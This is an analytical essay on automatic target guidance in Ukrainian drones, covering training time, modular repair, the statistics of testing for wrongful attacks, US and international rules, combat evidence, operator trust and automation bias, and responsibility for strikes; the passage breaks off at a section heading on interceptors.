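Makers of automatic systems can fairly answer complaints about complexity by pointing out that their drones are much easier to fly. FPV drones, which descend from racing and stunt models, are agile but unstable, and they can't really hover while the pilot looks for a target. Jajcay says graduates of the five-week basic course still need experience at the front, and real skill can take months. Most pilots he met had skipped the course and learned on the job. Typhoon's estimate of at least three months to reach beginner level presumably covers more skills, including repair.

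The automatic functions take less than a day to learn, and sometimes as little as 30 minutes, according to CSIS. The maker of the ZIR module says the basics of its targeting system take one day to learn. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says new operators can reportedly learn the TFL-1 in about 10 seconds, which is enough time to learn which switch starts the lock but not when the lock is likely to fail.

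But lessons on guidance add to the flying course instead of replacing it. One extra day would make a five-week course of 25 training days 4% longer. The course would get shorter only if the school could drop some of the practice in hitting targets manually, and no army has published how much it could drop.

The savings may be larger after the course. Steering into a moving truck is one of the hardest parts of the job, so a module could let a pilot with a few weeks' experience hit targets that once took months of practice. For an army short of pilots, that could matter more than the length of the course. But if the module fails or the target is in a doorway, the pilot still needs to be able to steer by hand. Kostiuk and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from Ukraine, that armies should train people early because the training cycle can't be shortened.

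### Making automatic drones easier to repair

Drone makers could prevent some of the maintenance problems by using the same plugs and command format for all modules and flight controllers. A workshop could then replace a guidance computer much as it replaces a radio. ZIR already builds on ArduPilot, a free, open-source autopilot program. CSIS also reports that Ukraine is registering guidance modules as separate products in line with NATO standards, which makes them easier to buy and to fit to different drones.

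Modular hardware also helps with physical damage. Crews can swap the Vector's nose sections and cameras, so a cracked lens doesn't ground the whole aircraft. A module could store the correct settings for each drone it supports and run a short check before take-off, comparing the drone's camera angle and software version with those settings. That would expose some faults a soldier can't see.

If a drone's design is open enough for Ukrainian technicians to read, Russian technicians can read it too when they capture one. Developers can limit the damage by encrypting only the target recognition and leaving the connections and flight settings open. A workshop could then fit and adjust the recognition module, but would still have to return it to its maker if the recogniser developed a fault. Simple drones have no recogniser, though Jajcay's unit, which had many suppliers, might have gained just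 as much from a radio that fitted every drone.

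## Testing a weapon that picks or follows its own target

A workshop can check a repaired FPV drone with a short flight. But one flight shows very little about newly installed guidance software, which may follow one truck across a field and lose the next one beside a hedge. Somebody has to verify the software first, by producing evidence that the weapon does what it should and nothing it shouldn't. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much of the attack the computer controls.

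### What testers have to show

A remotely piloted drone has to fly, respond to its pilot's commands and detonate at the right moment. A few dozen flights can reveal most faults, because testers can easily see when a drone doesn't respond or fails to explode. The pilot judges whether a target is a tank or a bus, so testers don't have to check whether the drone can tell them apart.

A drone with terminal guidance also has to stay on the target its pilot marked. Light, background and movement can break the lock, so testers have to vary them. Four kinds of vehicle, five backgrounds, three levels of light and three speeds make 180 combinations, and flying each one ten times takes 1,800 flights. That is a lot of flying, but the correct target on every flight is simply the vehicle the pilot marked.

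A fully autonomous weapon must also avoid attacking anything that isn't a target, including ambulances, tractors, its own army's trucks and soldiers, and enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nobody can write a complete list of these. The weapon also makes far more decisions. Suppose that on each flight it passes 200 objects it must not attack, and it mistakes one such object in 10,000 for a target. It will then attack something it shouldn't on about 2% of its flights, even though its error rate per object is very low.

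| Degree of control | What testers have to show | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The drone flies, obeys and detonates | The link drops or the charge fails |
| Terminal guidance | It also stays on the marked target | The lock slips to another object |
| Full autonomy | It also leaves everything else alone | It attacks a kind of vehicle that no tester thought of |

Success with terminal guidance is therefore only partial evidence that full autonomy would work. The Fourth Law's plans for its modules range from terminal guidance to autonomous search and destroy, according to DroneXL. Thousands of attacks on trucks that pilots had marked would show that the software can follow a truck, but almost nothing about whether it would pick a bus if it chose its own targets.

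### What ten hits in ten launches prove

The unit that hit with its first ten TFL-1 drones, in the trial Velhan describes, had an impressive start. It doesn't follow that the module always hits. If the true hit rate is p and the launches are independent, then:

chance of ten hits in ten launches = p¹⁰

A module that hits 90% of the time has a 35% chance of hitting ten out of ten. At a hit rate of 80% the chance is 11%, and at 74% it is 5%. Statisticians usually reject hit rates that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance, so the trial supports a true hit rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence. The range of 27 to 73% for the Nemesis brigade's 20 strikes uses a slightly stricter convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. By that convention, the minimum here would be 69%.

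A drone with the 43% hit rate of Jajcay's team would hit with all ten launches in about one of every 4,600 sets of ten, so luck is a poor explanation for the unit's result. A buyer can therefore learn a good deal from ten launches about whether guidance beats manual flying under those conditions.

The conditions matter more than the arithmetic, though. Ten launches against trucks on a clear day don't show how well a weapon will work in fog or woodland. If the Nemesis brigade's true hit rate had been 74%, the chance of ten or fewer hits in its 20 strikes would have been about 2%, so the two units probably faced different conditions or counted in different ways.

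The choice of which results to publish can also mislead. Velhan reports that around 20 brigades were using the TFL-1. If each had started with ten launches and the true hit rate was 80%, about two would have hit with all ten by luck. A perfect score is also more likely to reach a newspaper than eight hits out of ten.

### How many clean trials a rare mistake takes

Wrongful attacks should be rare, so testers hope to see none. A clean record proves little if it is short, since zero mistakes in ten flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. With n clean flights, the highest rate p that the result still allows satisfies:

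(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large n, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a weapon makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 flights, testers therefore need about 3,000 flights without a wrongful attack. If one occurs, they need about 4,700 flights in all. The last column of the table shows the cost of the clean trials at $550 each, assuming that every flight uses up a guided drone.

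| Rate to rule out | Trials with no wrongful attack | Trials if one occurs | Cost of the clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | $165,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | $1.65 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | $16.5 million |

The hard part of testing is staging 3,000 realistic situations in which the software could attack the wrong target. Testers would need many kinds of civilian vehicle, in different weather and among ruins, along with people who behave as civilians and wounded soldiers do. A flight over an empty field wouldn't test whether the software avoids attacking civilians, and 3,000 flights past the same parked bus would reveal little more than one. Money is a smaller obstacle, because Ukraine makes millions of drones a year and an unarmed test drone can turn away at the last moment and fly again.

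One wrongful attack in 1,000 is also a generous limit. An army that launched a million such drones a year could stay within it and still attack the wrong target almost 1,000 times. It would be fair to compare the software with human pilots, who also make mistakes, but no reliable public figure shows how often they attack the wrong target. Measuring the difference would take an even larger study. If pilots made two such mistakes per 1,000 attacks and the software made one, researchers would need about 23,500 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

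### Why the evidence expires

A test result holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose testers complete 3,000 clean flights in summer and the army then flies 10% of its missions over snow. The summer flights put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the error rate for the other 90% of missions but no limit on the rate over snow, so the overall rate could in theory be as high as 10%. It would almost certainly be much lower in practice, but the summer tests can't show that. Another 300 clean flights over snow would lower the limit on the overall rate to roughly 0.2%.

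Enemies also change the conditions on purpose, and developers respond with new software. Both changes make earlier tests less relevant. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small sets of pictures so they can update the models quickly. Retraining can shift settings throughout a model, so an update meant to help it recognize striped trucks may also change how it labels buses.

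If the enemy changes its disguise every 60 days and developers take 14 days to update the model, the army has 46 days to use the update before the next change. Testing it with 3,000 flights at 100 a day takes 30 of those days and leaves only 16. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to skip the long test, especially if the old software is missing most of its targets.

Test results for a remotely piloted drone stay valid longer than those for a drone that picks or follows its own target. A new jammer may force technicians to change the radio and test the new one, but new paint on the enemy's trucks doesn't affect whether the drone flies and responds to its pilot.

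This problem would be worst for weapons whose software kept learning during missions, since it could change after every flight. Lundgren and Wood argue that such weapons "almost certainly cannot be subjected to the necessary test". They use this to object to definitions that treat learning in use as part of autonomy. A weapon can choose its own targets without learning in use. If its settings stay fixed until its maker releases an update, testers can examine each version before it flies.

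### What simulation, limits and monitoring can replace

Simulation lets developers run large numbers of tests inexpensively. They can replay thousands of hours of recorded video through a new version of the software overnight and check whether it still ignores everything the old version ignored. They can also generate scenes that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. This is a good way to find faults, but software that passes in simulation may still fail in conditions the simulator doesn't reproduce. If its designers left out wet roads that reflect headlights, developers can't learn how the software responds to them, however many tests they run. Developers therefore still need real flights to check whether the simulator predicts real behaviour, but fewer than they would need to test everything in the air.

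An army can also reduce the number of chances for a mistake by limiting where and when the weapon works. For civilian vehicles:

wrongful attacks per flight = civilian vehicles met per flight × share attacked by mistake

Software that is acceptable in one place may be too dangerous in another, because the error rate it needs depends on how often the weapon meets civilian vehicles. Suppose wrongful attacks must stay below one per 1,000 flights. On a busy road where the weapon meets two civilian vehicles per flight, it must wrongly attack fewer than one in 2,000 of them, and showing that takes about 6,000 encounters without a wrongful attack. Along a stretch of front where it meets one civilian vehicle every 50 flights, an error rate of one in 20 would be low enough, and 60 encounters without a wrongful attack would show it.

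This limit replaces much of the software testing with a need to know who uses the area. If families return to a village, or aid workers start using a road, the estimate of one vehicle in 50 flights is wrong and the 60 encounters are far too few. The limit also doesn't protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are most likely to be at the front. And the weapon has to stay inside its permitted area, so its navigation must work under jamming and spoofing.

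Monitoring a weapon in use can catch faults that the tests missed. Developers compare what the software attacked with what was there, and withdraw a version that starts to fail. This is difficult with a single-use drone, because if jamming has cut the video, a second drone overhead may be the only way to see what it hit. Monitoring also finds a fault after it has done harm, so it can only limit how often the mistake recurs.

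Near misses are useful to developers because they happen more often than mistaken strikes. If the software locks on to a bus 20 times for every time the weapon hits one, and crews report those locks, developers can learn about the fault much sooner.

### What the rules require

The most detailed public rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), whose requirements increase in roughly the same three steps as the testing burden. The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided weapons as an example, so an ordinary FPV drone would probably fall outside it. Drones with terminal guidance count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, so they need realistic testing and a legal review but not the approval of senior officials.

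Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. The exceptions are mainly supervised defensive systems. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator picks the target. A drone can be semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model would count as autonomous.

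The directive also requires testing to show that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries". Because test results can become outdated, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Before the weapon is used, officials must also confirm that developers can reprogram it quickly. These requirements can conflict, since each quick fix may require more tests. Automated tools such as simulation are the directive's preferred way to check changes where feasible.

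The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks. The stated aim is to reduce them to "acceptable levels", and Pentagon officials set the thresholds, so the directive doesn't establish whether a weapon needs 300 trials without a wrongful attack or 30,000. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised these waivers and the ambiguity of key terms. There is also little evidence of how strict the review is in practice. Lawfare cites a Congressional Research Service report saying the agency knew of no weapon that had gone through the review by 2019.

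The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. In late July, Just Security, a law and policy website, described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

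A draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

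International law requires less detail. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are both members. The United States is not, but its directive requires a legal review. Reviewers have to ask, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target. They can rely partly on the pilot's judgement for terminal guidance, but they need test data about the weapon's mistakes if it selects targets itself. Article 36 doesn't specify a number of trials, and states don't have to publish their reviews or submit them to anyone else.

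On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

Under Ukraine's own process, called codification, the Defence Ministry registers a product and units can then order it through state procurement platforms, according to razomua.media's report on the Lupynis-10. The ministry has certified the TFL-1. Brave1's lock-on test is a sensible test of terminal guidance, but it doesn't measure what a drone would attack if it chose its own target. Ukraine still had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied the country, so there was no obvious legal point at which a product would face a harder test.

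This evidence does not suggest that formal rules keep automatic guidance out of Ukrainian units, since the TFL-1 was approved within months of going into combat. Such rules better explain slow adoption in countries at peace.

### Combat as a test

Ukraine tests guidance more quickly by issuing it to brigades and seeing whether it works. The 58th brigade based its praise for the TFL-1 on about four months of such use, according to Ukrainska Pravda. No test range can fully reproduce the Russian jamming, camouflage and artillery damage found at the front. Combat also provides large samples. If a brigade launches 400 guided drones and 240 hit, it can estimate the hit rate at between about 55 and 65%, a much narrower range than any published trial allows.

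Combat records are a much poorer measure of wrongful attacks than of hits. Crews have reason to keep the video of a hit, which earns them points, and much less reason to report a mistake. If the link fails before impact, they may not know a mistake occurred. Suppose a brigade makes 3,000 guided strikes and reports no wrongful attacks. If the reporting system would catch every mistake, the true rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If it would catch only one in ten, that limit rises to about one in 100.

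Even perfect reports would not show whether the software can choose the right targets, which is the most important question about full autonomy. As long as pilots mark every target, the strikes do not test that ability, no matter how many succeed.

Developers could collect some of that evidence by having the software pick targets, without acting on its choices, while a pilot flies the drone. The software would record which object it would have attacked, and analysts would compare its choice with the pilot's. Makers of self-driving cars use this method, which they call shadow mode. The method is limited because pilots also make mistakes, and because a drone searching by itself would fly over places that pilots avoid. But each flight would give analysts many decisions to check, and the software's mistakes would harm nobody.

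*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, argues that Russia is "learning from every engagement" with autonomous systems such as the V2U drone, and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. It recommends that American forces start experimenting in training exercises and analyze each mission systematically. Its account of Russia is not entirely consistent, since it also reports that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish. The paper is still right that an army can learn quickly from combat whether its weapons hit their targets. But an army learns from wrongful attacks only if it investigates them, and civilians are harmed each time. Developers of the Molniya could have learned about such attacks from the one that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station, if they were looking for that information.

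Ukrainian forces rely on the pilot to limit that risk by overriding the software. Whether the pilot is a real safeguard depends first on the link. Terminal guidance is most useful when jamming or a hill cuts the link, and then the pilot can't intervene:

share of wrongful attacks that remain = 1 − (share with a working link × share the pilot catches)

If the link survives in 40% of guided attacks and the pilot catches 80% of the errors in those, 68% of wrongful attacks still happen. If a fibre-optic cable survives in 95% of attacks, the figure falls to 24%. Testing new guidance software on fibre-optic drones would therefore protect bystanders much better, and developers would also see the video until impact.

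The pilot also needs time to notice a mistake. If the link adds a delay of 2.5 seconds, within the range CSIS gives, and the pilot takes 1.5 seconds to react, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers another 111 metres before it responds to the pilot's command. With a basic FPV camera, the pilot can tell a tank from a truck only from about 120 metres, which leaves a third of a second to notice a mistake. If the delay is only a tenth of a second, the pilot has almost three seconds, which is short but usable for someone who is watching closely, as pilots who have come to rely on the software may not be.

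The Hornet can suggest targets to its operator, but the operator's role in choosing them is uncertain. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said its guidance lets it "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory, and suggested that it can operate without a connection. If an operator confirms each target over a working link, a person can catch the software's errors while it is being tested in combat, but nobody can if the drone attacks after losing its connection. Nine of the 13 strike videos that France 24 examined came from more than 80 kilometres behind the front, where civilian traffic is likely to be heavier than near the trenches.

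## Whether operators and commanders trust automatic guidance

A guidance module that passes every test is still useless to an army if its pilots leave it switched off. Soldiers and researchers often explain such choices in terms of trust, which can mean believing that a drone will hit its target, believing that it will spare friendly troops and civilians, or being willing to take responsibility for the result.

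Any one of several concerns can keep a unit from using automatic guidance. A pilot who expects it to miss will fly by hand. A commander who expects it to hit may still ban it near a road that ambulances use. Another commander may trust the software but refuse to order an attack because nobody has settled who would take the blame for a mistake. A run of hits in a trial would probably change the pilot's mind, but it would do little to reassure the commander who worries about blame.

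### What front-line users say

Ukrainian soldiers who have spoken publicly about automatic guidance mostly discuss whether it finds and hits targets.

| Date | User | View | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Michael", commander of the Typhoon unit | Tests were inconclusive, and a skilled pilot could do as well | Euromaidan Press |
| May 2025 | Ihor Raikov, Khartiia brigade | Only a person can find well-hidden troops | Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko |
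| July 2025 | Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, 58th brigade | The TFL-1 "really works" | dev.ua |
| November 2025 | "Mex", pilot, 58th brigade | A hit 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without guidance | Pavlov and Hunder |
| November 2025 | "Tony", engineer, Nemesis brigade | Reliable guidance is "extremely difficult" to achieve | Velhan |
| October 2026 | A Ukrainian soldier | AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see | Radio Svoboda |

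The soldier in Radio Svoboda's October 2026 report used the word "super" for software that spots a target and puts a square on it. The report's headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", but the soldier's remark doesn't establish who decides to attack. A Radio Svoboda video from the same month is titled "Good that there is AI".

The warmest praise is also the most recent, which fits the improvement in the software since early 2025. But different people spoke each time, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The unit that tried the TFL-1 in 2025 is better evidence of a change of mind. According to Velhan, the unit ordered its first modules despite early scepticism, then 30 more after the first ten launches all hit. Its doubts were about performance, and good results overcame them.

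None of the six speakers in the table discussed civilians or who would answer for a wrongful strike. This may be because the pilot has usually chosen the target before the computer takes over. Soldiers may also be reluctant to discuss mistakes with journalists, so the speakers may still have had these worries.

Jajcay served on an FPV team but is not attached to flying by hand. He would advise NATO armies to buy mortars first and, for the rare precision strike, more expensive attack drones such as the American Switchblade, which he considers easier to use and more resistant to interference than FPV drones.

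### What surveys of American troops found

Most of the systematic research comes from the United States. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports a survey of about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to observe them. It distinguishes confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90% of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board.

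The survey ran from 2014 to early 2015 and concerned remotely piloted drones, so the respondents can't have been objecting to autonomy. Some wanted a pilot who shared their danger. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, stressed a technical reason for the objection, which was that drone pilots had only a narrow "soda straw" view of the ground. Better drones could widen that view.

Troops who had worked with drones more than average were slightly more likely to prefer them, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

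Anderson, Blair and colleagues, several of whom flew the drones in question, rejected the study's conclusions in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018). They pointed out that some respondents weren't qualified to direct air strikes, and that the researchers had found participants by asking earlier ones to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of like-minded acquaintances.

Anderson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from combat. During the fighting in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were close enough to endanger friendly forces, sometimes within 25 metres of them. Other aircraft were often available too, they say, which suggests that troops did not ask for drones only because they had nothing better. The survey and the combat record can both be accurate, because the battle came after the survey ended, and crews, equipment and training had improved.

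*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) addresses autonomy more directly. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which American forces used a new AI-enabled weapon or other military system. Each officer rated their trust in nine randomly generated versions, from strong distrust to strong trust. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how much each feature changed them.

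| Change in the imagined system or its results | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| The highest number of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| International oversight instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |

The results suggest that all three kinds of trust matter to officers. Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, partly because the scenarios ranged from almost none to very many. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 on average, and systems under shared control 0.68. These scores are about 3.4 and 3.7 on the original five-point scale, so even full autonomy scored above the neutral 3.

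One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The officer was treating reliability as a partial substitute for responsibility. The standard is also modest, and 59 trials without an error would be enough to support it.

*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's plainer account of the study for the Modern War Institute, says that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, a convenience sample that doesn't represent the American military. In November 2023 he put the same questions to nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities. The trainees trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and accepted more misidentified targets, especially when the system contributed most to the mission. Some of the senior officers' caution may therefore come from their age or rank.

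Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. An order to use an AI weapon is therefore weak evidence that the commander trusts it.

The American officers' answers apply only partly to Ukraine. Lushenko notes that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The stakes also differ. Suppose automatic guidance adds 20 hits per 100 launches but also causes one wrongful strike. An officer in a peacetime classroom may decide that isn't worth it, while one whose position will fall without the extra hits may accept it, even if they agree about how well the software works. The surveys are therefore a better guide to what worries officers than to how much risk they would accept in a war of survival.

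### Trusting the software too much

Soldiers can also rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, which researchers call automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe had failed, and crews were used to leaving them on automatic.

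The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the information.

To study both errors, Horowitz and Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

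People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't isolate harmful reliance. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to guidance software could leave pilots more confident than they should be.

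In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Among only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

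Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and random advice, that should leave about half of the easy AI rounds, or roughly 780 for the public. They count 1,592, almost exactly the number expected if all the easy AI rounds were included. If they were, many of the supposed rejections came from people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

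The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often than the public is more convincing, though their training may not be the reason. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, and the cadets three years later. The cadets also had no combat experience.

The experiment probably understates over-reliance on a drone whose software suggests targets, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A pilot who sees a square around a vehicle may never form a separate opinion, and has more reason to accept the suggestion after watching the software succeed 50 times. This matters less for a tracker, because the pilot chooses the target before switching it on, but the pilot may still wrongly assume that the lock will hold.

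### Whether reluctance reflects good judgement

Some reluctance to use automatic guidance may be a sound judgement about its reliability. If so, we would expect pilots to resist it where they can do better by hand and accept it where they can't. Michael of the Typhoon unit fits this pattern, since a module would add little for a pilot who already hits as often as it does. The sceptical unit that ordered more modules after ten hits also fits.

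In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI system made almost no difference. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding only to the description.

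Reliable software wouldn't remove every source of resistance, though. Several pilots whom Jajcay met "actively resist" fibre-optic drones, even though the cable prevents jamming. A person steers these drones throughout the attack, so the pilots can't have been objecting to a machine making decisions.

The pilots had a practical reason to resist the cable drone, because the cable restricts how it can turn. But that limit matters most to pilots who have spent months learning to fly an agile radio drone. Terminal guidance also takes over a skill that pilots worked hard to learn. Pilots may therefore resist a new drone partly because it makes their experience less useful. We can't tell from Jajcay's account how much of the resistance came from this and how much from a fair judgement of the cable's faults.

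Such resistance, whatever its cause, didn't stop fibre-optic drones from becoming the National Guard's standard weapon by September 2026. Habit and skill can explain some delay in adopting automatic guidance, but they are unlikely to prevent its adoption for long if commanders want it and it works.

Commanders can also trust manually piloted drones too much. The superiors of Jajcay's team insisted on flights into jammed areas, although the crews knew more about how reliable the drones were.

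### Who approves a strike and who answers for it

Ukraine's government wants far more automatic guidance. The Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* (2026) sets the goal of putting computer vision and AI on every front-line drone and says units already use more than 70 such systems. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine asked experts about President Zelensky's warning that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months.

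Ukraine's official position on human approval is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the rules are internal instructions, though commanders would then have little public guidance on what the rules allow.

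Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to a machine that is fast and seems authoritative. Operators could also defer to avoid blame, since they can blame the software if they accept a bad suggestion, but the mistake is visibly theirs if they overrule it and a real target escapes.

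The West Point results don't support the strongest version of this claim, since most participants kept their answer when the AI gave bad advice. But they had several seconds to decide, were not under fire, and could see enough of the partly hidden aircraft to check the advice. Human approval is likely to be a useful check when the operator has time and a good view, but close to a formality without either.

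Hoskins also expects a country in danger of destruction to use "whatever means possible", even where this clashes with international law. Jamming can cut the link a person needs to approve an attack. The argument for dropping human approval is that every attack lost this way leaves a Russian soldier or vehicle free to kill Ukrainians. On this view, a country fighting for its existence cannot accept a rule that stops so many of its strikes.

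How many attacks are lost by requiring human approval depends on when the link fails. Jajcay's team lost 31 of every 100 sorties to enemy jamming. Suppose that in 15 of those the pilot had already seen the target. Terminal guidance could have saved those attacks under the rule, because the pilot could have marked the target before losing the link. Only the other 16 would have needed a weapon that finds its own target. That number would be higher where jammers along the front line cut the link soon after launch. But a fibre-optic cable could save many attacks in both groups without removing the pilot.

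The argument also leaves out who would suffer from the mistakes. Much of the fighting takes place on Ukrainian land, so the civilians and friendly soldiers at risk are often the people the army is defending. The laws of war also apply equally to defender and attacker. Even a supporter of AI guidance such as Kirichenko (2025), who credits it with raising FPV accuracy to around 80%, still considers human judgement crucial in the final decision.

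A pilot's approval of a target doesn't settle who is responsible if the drone hits something else. If a pilot marks a truck, but the link fails and the tracker switches to a bus, the pilot, the developer and the commander could each plausibly blame the others. The pilot chose correctly and couldn't stop the attack, the developer wrote the software that switched targets, and the commander ordered the flight knowing that the link might fail.

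Removing the pilot leaves people with fewer decisions to make about an attack. In an article, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten drones searched for and attacked targets with no video link. He said they hit two soldiers and a truck, which people confirmed only by flying other drones there afterwards. Nobody picked those targets, so the main human decisions were whether to use the drones and where to send them, and responsibility would have to rest on those decisions.

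Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that clarity is needed. One possible rule would make the commander who approves an area answerable for what an autonomous weapon attacks there. Some commanders might then use these weapons more readily because they would know what the law expected of them, while others might refuse because they would bear the blame.

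## Tasks and wars in which armies have accepted more autonomy

Ukrainian soldiers still approve most attacks themselves, but Ukraine and Russia have both given computers a larger role in some tasks. Computers fly strike drones to refineries deep inside Russia, steer interceptors in the last seconds of flight and, in some Russian drones, apparently select targets. If armies keep pilots because machine vision is unreliable, easy to fool and hard to test, autonomy should spread first where those problems are small or where a pilot can't help.

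### Strikes beyond the reach of a radio

A pilot can't steer a drone by direct radio once it drops below the horizon. With an antenna a metres high and a drone d metres up, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly:

greatest radio distance = 4.1 × (√a + √d)

An antenna 20 metres above the ground can reach a drone flying at 200 metres from about 76 kilometres away. 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* (October 2026) reported that Ukrainian drones had several times attacked targets in Russia 2,000 kilometres or more away. A satellite link could in principle keep a pilot in control at that distance, but at 200 kilometres an hour the flight takes ten hours, and jamming at any point could end it.

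Planners therefore choose the target before launch and a computer flies the drone there. Armies accepted this arrangement decades ago. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and the technology site AIN trace its history in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026). The American Tomahawk cruise missile was already matching camera pictures to stored ones in the 1980s. In Russia's Kh-101 missile, the unit that processes such pictures weighs about 20 kilograms. Susanin, the optical navigation system in Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, needs only a computer the size of a credit card, so much cheaper aircraft can now use a method that once suited only expensive missiles.

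Ukrainian long-range drones almost certainly fly automatically, given the distances they cover. Kostiantyn Kryvolap, an outside aviation expert, told 24 Канал that AI also helps them aim when they reach the target, but this claim relies on his word alone.

A refinery is among the easiest targets for machine vision because it does not move, is hundreds of metres across, and appears in satellite pictures from above, much as the drone will see it. The software has to find one known object in a known place, so developers can test it on pictures of that object. A person has also decided beforehand that the refinery is worth attacking. But that decision may be ten hours old when the drone arrives, and nobody can call off the attack if the drone has lost its communications link.

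Distant moving targets are much harder to hit than fixed ones. Molfar and AIN point out that without a satellite network such as Starlink, or a chain of radio relays, an army can hit distant targets only if it already has their coordinates. Software that searches an area could also attack trains or trucks there. They think this is why Russia is working towards full autonomy in its long-range weapons. If they are right, the lack of a communications link is pushing Russia to automate the choice of target as well as the flight.

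### Interceptors in the air

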